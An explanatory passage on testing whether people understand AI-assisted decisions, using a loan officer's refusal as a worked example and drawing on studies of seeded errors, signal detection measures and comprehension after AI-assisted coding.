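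Bloomfield proposed that decision-makers write a *Personal Understanding Statement*, which sets out what they understand and why that is enough for the decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) explains how to write and test one. The paper covers decisions about deploying advanced AI, so a lender would be unlikely to want a full statement for each loan. The lender could instead ask an officer for one when they start approving a certain type of loan, and use shorter tests on individual files.

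The statement begins with the claim "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". The person must then show that they understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to consider. A loan officer who explains a refusal perfectly would fail the last requirement if they had never considered asking the applicant to come back in two months, when one of her debts ends.

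For each of these, the person demonstrates five capabilities:

- **Reason:** trace how the main conclusions follow from the evidence, and identify the arguments that matter most.
- **Explain:** give a coherent account in their own words, including to someone who challenges it.
- **Predict:** say what would happen if something changed, such as a piece of evidence becoming weaker.
- **Challenge:** come up with plausible objections and notice simplifications that carry too much weight.
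- **Revise:** say how the argument would have to change to support the decision, and whether that is feasible.

No one can explain every part of a complicated system without help. Barrett and colleagues distinguish *direct grasp*, where people can reconstruct and defend a part themselves, from *warranted deference*, where they rely on someone else's understanding and give grounds for doing so. People who defer must still know what role the part plays. A loan officer may not be able to explain why the ceiling is 40% and not 42%, but can say that the risk team sets it from the lender's records of unpaid loans and reviews it every year. "The vendor is well known" would be a poor ground, because a vendor's reputation doesn't show whether its system works on this lender's files.

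The paper leaves unclear what a chief executive has to show when they defer to a technical director, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. At a lender, the officer may rely on the manager, the manager on the risk team, and the risk team on the vendor. If the vendor never tested the system on seasonal workers, everyone can name somebody they trust, but nobody understands how the system treats those workers.

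People also keep a register of what they do not understand, recording how well they grasp each item and whether the decision depends on it. The officer can leave the question about 40% and 42% in the register, because the refusal depends only on what the ceiling is. But the refusal also depends on the applicant's income. If the officer doesn't know whether the system took that figure from a payslip or from the applicant's own statement, they have to find out, rely on someone they have good reason to trust, or put off the decision.

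In one proposed test, the person explains the system to a colleague without notes and takes 15 minutes of questions. The person passes if the colleague can then restate the dangers and controls, and if the person never falls back on "the case says so". In another, an expert prepares six changes in secret, and the person must predict the effects of at least five correctly or with good reasoning. Other proposed tests include defending the argument without automated help, finding planted errors, and saying what evidence would reverse the recommendation.

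Barrett and colleagues devised these tests but did not try them on decision-makers. Four team members wrote parts of the statement for an imaginary robotics company. They report that writing them made them admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the safety argument themselves. This is encouraging, but the group was very small and was assessing its own method. Nobody knows yet whether five out of six is a sensible pass mark, or whether people who pass make better decisions. One of the tests for revising an argument is still missing. The plan also lets people mark some of their own answers, which the lending experiment gives good reason to avoid.

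### Five questions about one refusal

A lender can still use the five capabilities to write questions. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) recommends specifying the task, the tools allowed, the criteria, the assessor and what should trigger a new test. Here the officer explains one refusal using the policy manual, a calculator and the file with the system's text removed. Two experienced colleagues mark the answers. The officer takes a new test when the vendor updates the model or the lender changes its policy.

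Suppose the file contains no mistake, so the officer only has to explain the refusal. The applicant earns €2,500 a month and pays €950 in rent. She also pays €500 on a student loan, €400 on a car and €200 on furniture, with two instalments left on the furniture. Her debt payments total €1,100, or 44% of her income. The lender's limit is 40%, counting only existing debts, and the system recommends declining.

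| Capability | Question | Passing answer | Failing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Which facts does the refusal depend on? | Her income, the three payments and the 40% ceiling. Rent plays no part. | Her finances look weak overall. |
| Explain | How would you tell her why? | She pays €1,100 a month on debts, and at her income the limit is €1,000. | Her ratio exceeds our threshold. |
| Predict | What would the system recommend if the furniture were paid off? What if her rent fell by €300? | Approve in the first case, since debts take 36%. Decline in the second, since the ratio ignores rent. | Approve in both cases, because she would have more money. |
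| Challenge | When would this refusal be a mistake? | If the payslip came from an unusual month, such as one with unpaid leave. | If the AI got something wrong. |
| Revise | New payslips show that she normally earns €2,900. What now? | Debts take 38%, so this reason for refusing is gone. I would check the rest of the file again. | I would run it through the system again. |

The passing predictions are correct only if the system follows the 40% rule, so a colleague should run both altered files beforehand. If the system does something else, the marking guide has to change. Running the file again is sensible at work, and it fails here only because it doesn't show that the officer knows what the new income changes.

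An officer gets two points for a correct answer they can defend when asked a follow-up question, one for a correct answer that they can't defend or that needed a hint, and none for an answer that is wrong or would fit any refused applicant. The lender should keep the five marks separate, because an officer who scores zero on prediction and full marks on the rest would still total eight out of ten, and that total would hide the fact that they may give applicants bad advice.

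One answer to the second question shows how the follow-up works. An officer would tell the applicant: "You pay €1,100 a month for your student loan, car and furniture. With your income, the limit is €1,000. The furniture will be paid off in two months, and then you'd be at €900, so it's worth applying again." A marker asks whether borrowing less would help the applicant. The officer says no, because the limit applies to the debts she has now, and earns two points.

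Another officer says, "The application was declined because the debt-to-income ratio of 44% exceeds the permitted maximum of 40%, indicating an elevated risk of repayment difficulties." This is all true. Asked the same follow-up question, the officer says a smaller loan would reduce the risk and improve the applicant's chances. That is a reasonable guess about lending in general, but it is wrong under this policy, and the applicant would apply for a smaller loan and be refused again. The answer earns one point.

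### Marking the answers fairly

Even with a clear guide, two people will sometimes disagree about an answer. In the experiment with the curves, two researchers separately sorted all 200 written descriptions into correct, incorrect and none. They agreed on 173, or 86.5%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, so researchers usually also report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

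Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the markers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. Baer and colleagues report a kappa of 0.745, which implies chance agreement of about 47%. The markers achieved roughly three quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance, and they settled the 27 cases on which they disagreed by discussion.

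This is decent agreement, but the markers had only three categories and a rule that they knew for certain. Judging an explanation of a loan is harder. If one marker had worked alone, the other might have marked about one description in seven differently. That matters little for an average over 200 people, but a lot for an officer whose job depends on the result. At a lender, the two colleagues should mark separately before they talk, preferably from a transcript without the officer's name. If they often disagree about the same question, the lender should rewrite it.

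Follow-up questions protect against rehearsed answers only if officers cannot predict them. Once a few people have taken the test, everyone will know about the furniture question. The lender can prepare many changes to income, debts and policy, and draw two at random for each officer. A marker can also ask about something the officer has just said, such as why the rent doesn't count. But markers who improvise every question may ask easier ones of colleagues they like, so every officer should get the same number of follow-ups, of similar difficulty.

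Some people understand a decision well but explain it badly, perhaps because they are nervous or working in their second language. The marking guide should give no points for style, and officers should be free to answer with a calculation or by pointing to a line in the bank statement. The prediction and revision questions also help, because an answer as short as "decline, rent isn't in it" can be complete. If an officer does well on these questions but explains badly, the lender can offer another attempt in writing or in another language before concluding that the officer doesn't understand.

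But the test should still include a mark for explaining. Some of the people who predicted the curves correctly had described the wrong pattern, so an officer who predicts well but explains badly may not know the right reason. And if the job includes telling applicants why the lender turned them down, an officer who can't do this has a problem, although training in conversation may solve it better than training in credit.

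### Two difficult cases

An officer could memorise the system's paragraph, the policy and the answers to last year's follow-up questions, then explain the refusal fluently and in the right terms. If a colleague could repeat his explanation afterwards, he would pass that part of the test by Barrett and colleagues. New figures are a better check. If the marker raises the income to €2,700 and the officer cannot say that debts now take about 41% of it, he was reciting what he had memorised.

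If he gets this right, and keeps getting it right with other figures, it no longer matters that he began by memorising. He can apply the rule to cases he has never seen, and the lender should give him the points. He may still have no answer when the marker asks what would make the refusal a mistake, because last year's answer was about self-employed applicants and this applicant has a salary. He would then pass on predicting and fail on challenging, and both results would be accurate.

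An expert who reaches the same answer through different reasoning is harder to mark. For instance, a loan assessor with 20 years' experience might never calculate the ratio. She sees that €950 goes on rent and €1,100 on debts, which leaves the applicant €450 a month to live on before taking the new loan, and says that no responsible lender would add to those debts. A marker who looks for "44%" and "40%" would give her no marks, although she may have the better argument. The tests of Barrett and colleagues allow for this in places. For example, someone who ranks the important parts of a system differently from the safety case can still pass by defending the difference.

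The expert should get full marks for the case against the loan. Her reasoning is also a useful check on the system, because an error in the system's ratio would not mislead her. But she has not yet shown that she knows why the system recommended declining. She might predict that it would approve the loan if the rent fell by €300, since the applicant would then have €750 to live on, but it would still decline. She might also advise the applicant to find a cheaper flat, which would not help the applicant's next application.

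She might instead say that the system will still decline because it looks only at debts, and that she thinks this is too crude. Then she understands both the case and the system, and she should not lose points for disagreeing.

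## Finding where the reasoning may fail

An officer who explains a refusal well may still miss an error in it, so a lender also has to test whether its officers can find faults. The lender can ask them to identify a wrong recommendation, mark the step where it goes wrong, or name a condition under which reasoning that looks sound would fail. These tasks usually get harder in that order.

### Noticing, locating and predicting a fault

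To show noticing, the officer only has to read the file and say whether the recommendation is sound. These answers are quick to mark, but an officer who guesses will get about half of them right. An officer may also reject the recommendation about the applicant with the repaid car loan for a bad reason, such as a general dislike of the system.

Locating an error is harder to do by luck, because the officer has to point to the €350 and say what is wrong with it. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) scored these two parts separately in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. Participants earned one point for marking the right place and up to one more for describing the fault, with half a point for a partly right description.

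The lender has to decide beforehand which place counts as the correct answer. The car loan makes the €1,350 total wrong, which makes the 45% wrong, which makes the refusal wrong. Khanna and colleagues call the bad decision that a user sees a *failure* and the erroneous reasoning behind it a *fault*. An officer who marks the 45% has found a consequence of the fault and should get partial credit at most. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) also asked nine experienced users of AI reasoning models to identify erroneous steps and their root causes as separate tasks.

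Predicting a failure is harder because the file contains no mistake to find. Suppose the system recommends a loan for a ski instructor whose recent payslips show €3,000 a month. She pays €900 a month on debts, or 30% of her income, and everything in the recommendation is true. An officer says the recommendation would be wrong if she earned much less in summer, and predicts that the system would approve the loan anyway.

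Two colleagues first check whether the condition matters under the lender's policy. If she earns only €1,200 a month for half the year, her average income is €2,100 and debts take 43% of it. A lender that uses average income and a 40% ceiling would refuse her. A colleague then adds low summer payslips to a copy of the file and runs it through the system. If the system still recommends approval, the officer has predicted a real failure. If it now recommends refusal, the officer has found a weakness in the original argument, but the system handles it. The two findings should earn separate points.

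The colleague should also run a copy with summer payslips of €3,000, to check whether extra documents alone change the recommendation. Each run should be repeated a few times because the system's answers may vary. Officers should name no more than, say, three conditions, since someone who listed 20 could get one right by luck.

### Planting errors on purpose

Real errors are awkward for testing because nobody knows how many there are. If officers catch 12 in a month, they may have missed three or 30. A *seeded error* is a known mistake that someone places in the material on purpose to see whether a reviewer finds it. A lender could run a test with seeded errors as follows:

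1. Choose old files in which the system's recommendation and reasons were right, and have two experienced colleagues confirm this.
2. Put one error in some of the files, for example by replacing a bank statement with one that shows a loan has ended. Write down where the fault is and why it matters.
3. Ask someone else to check that each changed file contains the intended error and no others.
4. Leave the remaining files sound and mix them with the faulty ones in random order.
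5. Ask the officer for a verdict on every file, and for the place and reason whenever they object.
6. Count how many faulty files and how many sound files the officer rejected.

The changed files need checking because it is easy to add a second error by accident. Park and colleagues altered texts on moral questions and asked two annotators to inspect them. The annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of cases and found an unintended one in 3.3%. Researchers have also tested programmers using small planted changes to a program, which software engineers call mutations.

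The sound files matter just as much as the faulty ones, because an officer who rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of faulty files. In the study by Park and colleagues, 15.5% of the people who read a sound text said it contained an error. Some of the 39% who objected to a text with a missing step would therefore probably have objected to any text.

### Telling skill from suspicion

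The *hit rate* is the share of faulty items that a reviewer marks as faulty, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly marks as faulty. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, combines them into a measure of *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. *z* is 0 for 50% and about 1 for 84%. A reviewer who rejects sound and faulty files equally often has a d′ of 0, no matter how many errors they catch.

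Suppose two officers, Ines and Jonas, review the same set of files.

| | Ines | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 60% |
| *z* of the hit rate | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| *z* of the false-alarm rate | −1.28 | 0.25 |
| d′ | 2.12 | 1.39 |

Jonas catches more errors, but Ines is better at telling faulty files from sound ones. If she became suspicious enough to reject 60% of the sound files, her d′ of 2.12 implies that she would catch about 99% of the errors. If Jonas rejected only 10% of the sound files, he would catch about 54% of the errors. Both figures assume that the bell-curve model fits the two officers, which the lender would have to check.

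A lender shouldn't rely on d′ alone, because it doesn't measure how readily a reviewer objects. A second measure, *c*, does. It is half the sum of the two *z* values with the sign reversed, which gives 0.22 for Ines and −0.95 for Jonas. A negative value means the reviewer objects readily. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI models as checkers of other AI systems, notes that accuracy can change because a judge sees the difference better or because the judge has become more suspicious. Ines could improve by learning to read bank statements, but Jonas may first need to learn when not to object.

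Among 1,000 files with 50 errors, Ines would catch 40 errors and wrongly object to 95 sound files. Jonas would catch 47 or 48 errors but wrongly object to 570 sound files, which would create far more unnecessary work. The lender might still want Ines to be more suspicious if a missed error would be disastrous and rechecking a file took only a minute.

The formula gives no finite result when someone catches every error or raises no false alarms, because *z* is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of items. With this correction, an officer who finds 20 of 20 errors gets a hit rate of 20.5/21, or 97.6%.

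### How many errors a test needs

Suppose Ines's hit rate of 80% comes from finding 16 of 20 seeded errors. Her true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92% (a 95% Wilson interval). A colleague who found 12 of the 20 could easily be just as good at finding errors.

Her false-alarm rate is also uncertain. If she wrongly rejected two of 20 sound files, her true rate could be from about 3% to 30%. Given both uncertainties, her d′ of 2.12 has a range of roughly 1.1 to 3.1, which includes Jonas's 1.39. A test with 40 files therefore cannot reliably show that Ines has the higher sensitivity, though it would show clearly that Jonas objects to more sound files.

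Testing Ines on more files narrows the range for her hit rate, but slowly. If she found 80 of 100 errors, the range would still be about 71% to 87%. Reviewing 100 faulty and 100 sound files at five minutes each would take nearly 17 hours, so a lender would have to spread the reviews over months.

Experiments can use fewer items per person because they average over many people. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), for example, gave each of 125 students ten explanations of school mathematics problems, some with planted errors. This can be enough to compare ways of displaying an explanation, but ten items are too few to assess any one student well. A lender can likewise pool its officers' results to estimate how well they do as a group, but it should give them different errors. If 30 officers all review the same 20 errors, the estimate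 depends heavily on whether those 20 happened to be easy.

### A debriefing procedure from 2022

Khanna and colleagues tested whether a fixed procedure helps people find an AI agent's faults. They adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed for debriefing soldiers. Their 65 participants knew strategy games well but had never taken a class on AI. They watched an agent play a simplified version of StarCraft II and saw a diagram of the moves it had considered, the results it expected and its estimated chances of winning.

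The diagrams contained ten bugs, five at each of two points in the game. The researchers found them in the agent's predictions and exaggerated those that were too small to notice easily. In one, the agent predicted that an opponent would have two soldiers of a certain kind in the next round, although the opponent had only one building for them and each building produces only one soldier per round.

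After each decision, the 33 people in the review group said what the agent had done, why they thought it did that and what they would change. They described each problem they found in the same way, could give it a label, and had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another. The other 32 people said only what the agent had done and moved around the diagram as they liked.

| Average per person | With the review | Without it |
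|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that matched a bug | 17.9% | 11.6% |

A larger share of the review group's reports was also correct, so the procedure seems to have improved people's judgment and not just led them to report more problems. Someone who reports twice as many problems will find more bugs by luck alone. The study does not show which part of the procedure helped. It also had no set of items without problems, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated.

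Even with the review, people missed more than three quarters of the bugs, and most of their reports didn't match any bug. Some of those reports may have been reasonable criticisms of the agent's strategy, because the researchers had told everyone that the agent would lose and that anything they considered a problem counted as one.

The diagram showed the agent's actual search through possible moves, whereas a language model's reasoning text may not show what produced its answer. The procedure might still help at a lender. Asking "what did the system decide, why, and what would you change?" about every file takes little effort, and a seeded-error test could show whether the questions help officers find more faults.

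### Readers of AI reasoning in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments use reasoning that language models wrote. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge and presented each solution in six formats. The researchers planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some solutions. Participants marked the faulty step or said that there was none, then chose the type of error from a list that included three incorrect options. Their choice helps show whether they understood the error or just found a step suspicious.

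In the plain step-by-step format, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of sound solutions. When the model stated a plan before carrying it out, they found the faulty step 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2% of sound solutions. Yet more people preferred the format with the plan (26%) than plain steps (22%). The format voted best for locating errors was one that split the problem into subproblems. Participants using it found the faulty step 90.5% of the time but also raised the most false alarms (20.8%).

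Each person gave one answer per format, so these percentages rest on few answers. A rate of 7.7% could be two false alarms in 26, and 20.8% could be five in 24, a difference that may well be chance. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is probably real. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, with some solutions sound and others faulty, so they could sometimes find an error by comparing solutions, which a loan officer cannot do. Still, a lender choosing how its system displays reasons has cause to test which format helps officers find errors, instead of asking which one they like.

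We can compare kinds of error using the study by Park and colleagues. The d′ values below are calculated from the published rates and describe the readers as a group, because each participant read only one text.

| Text | Readers who reported an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |

Readers can see a contradiction in the text itself, but they can notice a missing step only if they know what should be there. Readers who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as those who had read a sound text (averages of 3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Readers who noticed an error averaged 1.99.

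The researchers also varied the tone of the texts. Readers reported an error in 50.4% of texts with cautious wording such as "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5% of texts with confident wording such as "definitely". Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording makes readers scrutinize a text less. But these averages seem to include texts whose reasoning was sound, so confident wording may partly have made readers less willing to report errors, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

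In their study of school graduates, Palod and colleagues also report *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. People who saw the model's reasoning text accepted 64.5% of all answers, and 41.9% of those were wrong. Since half of all the answers were wrong, these readers must have accepted about 54% of the wrong answers and 75% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.57.

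False trust also depends on how often the system is wrong. If only five answers in 100 had been wrong, and people had still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates observed, false trust would have been about 4%. A lender whose system is rarely wrong could therefore report very low false trust even if its officers accept more than half of the wrong answers.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

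A high score for finding seeded errors is useful only if real errors resemble them. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 1,068 failed attempts by an AI model at mathematics word problems. Only 32.9% contained a false equation. In the rest, the model had often carried out a wrong plan correctly, or had misread the question and solved the wrong problem without a mistake.

Many planted errors are of a kind that is easier to spot. Lim and colleagues used only wrong calculations and false premises because they needed errors with a known location. Park and colleagues found that missing steps, the hardest type of error for their readers to spot, were also the most common type in texts that six AI models wrote without planted errors. If a lender tests its officers by changing 45% to 54% in a few files, high scores may only show that they can spot a kind of mistake its system rarely makes.

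The lender can get more realistic errors from complaints, successful appeals and files that a senior colleague corrected. It can then copy these errors into other files, changing as little else as possible. This still leaves out errors that nobody has noticed, so a good result may be too optimistic.

People taking a test also know that they are looking for errors. Park and colleagues asked every reader whether the reasoning contained one, but no one asks a loan officer this during ordinary work. A warning may make people read more carefully, or it may just make them object more often. Neither Park and colleagues nor Lim and colleagues compared warned readers with unwarned ones, so their results don't show how large either effect is.

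Park and colleagues tried different instructions on AI models. With a general question about errors, the models detected 31% of missing steps and raised false alarms on 20% of sound texts. When the instructions described the possible kinds of error, detection rose to 79% with no increase in false alarms, and d′ rose from about 0.35 to 1.65. Instructions that targeted missing steps raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%, and d′ fell to 1.28. People may respond differently, but a lender would probably do better to teach officers what errors look like than to tell them to be alert.

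The lender can test how officers do without a specific warning by putting seeded files into their normal work. Officers should know that this happens from time to time, but not which files are seeded, and someone must stop those files before a decision goes out. Comparing the results with those from an announced test would show how much the announcement matters, and repeating the exercise could show whether detection declines over time.

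### Checking without explaining, and explaining without checking

Mathematics now offers clear cases in which people know that reasoning is correct before they can explain it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones, and wrote no ordinary paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that, a day later, independent mathematicians confirmed all the steps with several checking programs. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that mathematicians will probably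 need years to explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

Aaronson was in a similar position with a conjecture about quantum computing that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he writes that he believes the AI-produced proof, though he has not yet understood it, because Lean has checked it and other experts have gone over it and understood it. These are unusually good grounds, and his deference is warranted, but by his own account he could not yet explain the proof unaided.

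An English write-up of a proof does not always help. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on a problem that an OpenAI model then solved. The proof came with a paper and a Lean certificate, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She had to ask a model to assemble claims scattered across the text.

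People can also check first and explain afterwards. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect all the points in a network. It gives a method that researchers had sought for decades, one that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the network's size. In a statement quoted in Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they say that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention" and that they first verified the argument carefully, then simplified and clarified it. This account doesn't test what each of them can explain alone, but they had to follow the argument to simplify it, whereas someone who runs a Lean checker can learn that a proof is correct without following it.

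A lender can automate only part of its checking in this way. A program can confirm that €1,350 is 45% of €3,000 and that 45% is above 40%, but these numbers do not show that the applicant has repaid her car loan. A loan recommendation starts from claims about the applicant, not from agreed axioms as a mathematical proof does, so someone has to compare those claims with the documents.

A reader who can explain a solution fluently can still miss a fault in it. *Detection Is Not Enough* gives an example in which a model multiplies 16 eggs by the three that someone ate at breakfast. All four equations in the solution are true, and the solution uses every number in the question and ends with an amount of money, as the question asked. A reader could explain each line in their own words and correctly work out what the solution would give for 20 eggs. They would find the fault only by asking why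 the solution multiplies the eggs by the number eaten, when eating three of 16 leaves 13.

Similarly, a loan officer can answer every follow-up question about the 45% argument correctly without noticing that the car loan has been repaid. In some of the seeded files, the system's paragraph should therefore be internally consistent, so that only a payslip or bank statement reveals the fault.

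## Experiments on what people understand after working with AI

A loan officer who writes a credit memo with an AI system takes some part in the reasoning, and so may understand the memo better than a recommendation the officer only receives. Researchers have begun to test this by having people produce something with AI, then taking the AI away and asking them about their own work.

Most of these experiments use computer programs. A program stays as its author left it, so researchers can later show someone a piece of it and ask what it does. They can plant a fault by changing a plus to a minus. They can also find out what changing a line would do by running the program, whereas two senior loan officers may disagree about what a credit memo should have said.

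Software researchers also had decades of code comprehension tests to build on, though nearly all of them used code written by someone else. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) examined a review of 95 experiments on understanding code and found none that tested people on their own code.

### Questions about one's own program

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web page for "zic-zac-zoe", a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half worked with a coding agent, which edited the program itself while they accepted or rejected the changes. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their program and offered only a few generic lines of code at a time, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The experiment had no group without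 AI, partly because people assigned to work without AI often use it anyway.

The agent users met more of the requirements and finished sooner. Everyone then answered 12 questions that another AI model had written about their own program. Nobody had told them to expect questions, and they could see only the code snippets that the questions included.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
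| Which of these names occur in your program? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this line were different? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap, 37 percentage points, is probably the least important. The two snippets did the same thing, so students couldn't use their understanding to choose between them and had to remember which one was theirs. People naturally recognise a line more often if they have typed it. A loan officer, for example, doesn't need to remember whether a memo said "monthly debts" or "debts per month".

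The 23-point gap in understanding what the code was for is more worrying. These students had handed in a working game, but many could not pick the purpose of one of its main parts from a list.

Agent users did as well as chatbot users on the questions about changes, which come closest to the prediction questions a lender might ask. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions were too easy, or that agent users still understood how their page behaved. Students may also have answered some of them from general knowledge. For example, anyone who knows web design can say what happens when a page loses the line that centres it. The groups were also small, so the study could have missed a real gap of up to about 18 points.

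Averaged over the four types, agent users scored 67% and chatbot users 84%. How well students completed the game was a poor guide to how well they understood it. A statistical model based on students' group and prior knowledge of web design explained 40% of the variation in comprehension, and adding their success at the task raised this only to 42%. Among the agent users, beginners handed in programs as good as the experts' but understood them less. A lender that judged its officers by the quality of their memos could easily overestimate their understanding in the same way.

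Finally, the students had 20 minutes to extend their game with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Neither group could use the agent, but both could use the restricted chatbot, so the task doesn't show what they could do without AI. The two groups did about equally well.

Balepur and colleagues think two effects cancelled out. In one of their statistical models, starting from a better program raised the agent users' results by about 18 percentage points, and understanding it less lowered them by about 20. These figures are less certain than the comparison between the groups, because the researchers assigned the tools at random but could not assign understanding. A talented student, for example, would probably do well on both the questions and the extension. Still, an officer may also manage to update a memo mainly because the AI drafted it clearly.

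### Finding faults in one's own program

Oertel and colleagues directly tested how well people locate faults in programs. Their 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short program alone, produced another with an AI chat, and only read a description of what a third should do. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. Both programs that each participant produced had to pass a set of tests.

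The experimenter then planted four small faults in each of these two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. The numbers differed so that people couldn't stop at a count they expected. Participants searched for the faults without help. Until then, they had believed the study was about code quality and efficiency, so they had no reason to memorise their programs.

| | Written alone | Written with AI | Never seen before |
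|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average search time | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked places that were not faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People found 11% more faults in the code they had written alone (124 of 140, compared with 112 of 140) and took 20% less time. The difference in faults found was roughly one for every three people.

The researchers did not test either of these differences separately for statistical significance, but they did test a combined measure, the seconds a person needed per fault found. After adjusting for experience and other factors, they estimated 32.5 seconds for self-written code and 41.6 for code written with AI (p = 0.043). If there were no real difference, chance would produce one at least this large about 4% of the time, just under the usual limit of 5%. The difference between code written with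 AI and unfamiliar code was much clearer, at 41.6 against 87.2 seconds, so working with the AI had evidently taught people something about their programs.

Part of what participants gained from writing code themselves was a memory of it. They said they had spotted 59% of the faults they found in self-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the code written with AI. Someone who remembers typing a plus sign can notice that it has become a minus without working out what the line does.

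The researchers planted the faults after people had finished, so a good memory of the original helped. This limits what a lender can learn from the experiment, because if the AI makes an error while the officer is writing the memo, the error is part of the original. An officer who never opened the bank statement would remember a debt share of 45%, see 45% and be satisfied. To test whether officers catch such errors, the lender would have to plant one in the AI's draft before the officer starts work.

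Participants took about 25 minutes to write a program alone and 15 with the AI, though using the AI added half a minute to the later search. For such small programs that tradeoff looks worthwhile, unless one of the extra faults they missed is serious.

### Learning a new tool with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn the ideas behind their work when an AI helps them do it. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. All of them could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks and was told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz on Trio without AI, which covered the library's concepts, what pieces of code do, and errors in code.

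The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.010), a difference reported in the paper as 17%, though it is closer to 15% of 27. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors. The typical programmer without the assistant ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with it. Shen and Tamkin think that solving those errors taught people how Trio works. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the number of errors. A loan officer who never has to work out why two documents disagree may likewise get little practice at noticing when they do.

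Anthropic, where Tamkin works, sells coding assistants, so the company had no obvious commercial reason to hope for this result.

In one pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After the researchers stressed the rule, about 25% of participants still used it. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings to make sure people followed the rule. A lender that emails its officers a test and asks them not to use AI should expect some of them to use it anyway, and should have someone in the room to supervise.

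### Two experiments that found no clear difference

Not every experiment shows a loss of understanding. In *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming*, Qiao and Haque (2025) had 18 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar sports website, once without AI and once with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. With Copilot, the students' programs passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automatic tests, up from 3.9 without it. On questions about the website's code, students scored 7.9 points without Copilot and 7.2 with it, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). On the only open question, which asked them to explain in one sentence how three parts of the program work together, they earned 52% of the points in both conditions.

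All participants worked without Copilot first, so they had spent more time with the same website when they answered the questions about their work with Copilot. This may have hidden a loss of comprehension. Oertel and colleagues cite a later version of the study with 15 participants, which also found that Copilot improved performance but not comprehension.

Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, asked 21 students to add user registration to an online shop with nearly 250 files of code. Eleven could use ChatGPT. Afterwards, all the students sketched how the parts of the system fit together and answered multiple-choice questions. Those who could use ChatGPT scored 0.59 out of 1 on average, and the others scored 0.62.

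Everyone then built a similar login function without AI or the web. One of the 11 students who had used ChatGPT succeeded, as did two of the 10 who had not. These numbers are too small to show whether using ChatGPT in the first task made a difference.

The comprehension scores came from 21 people and varied widely, so the true effect of ChatGPT on comprehension could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 25 percentage points to a gain of about 20. The 17-point gap that Balepur and colleagues found falls within that range, so the studies don't contradict each other.

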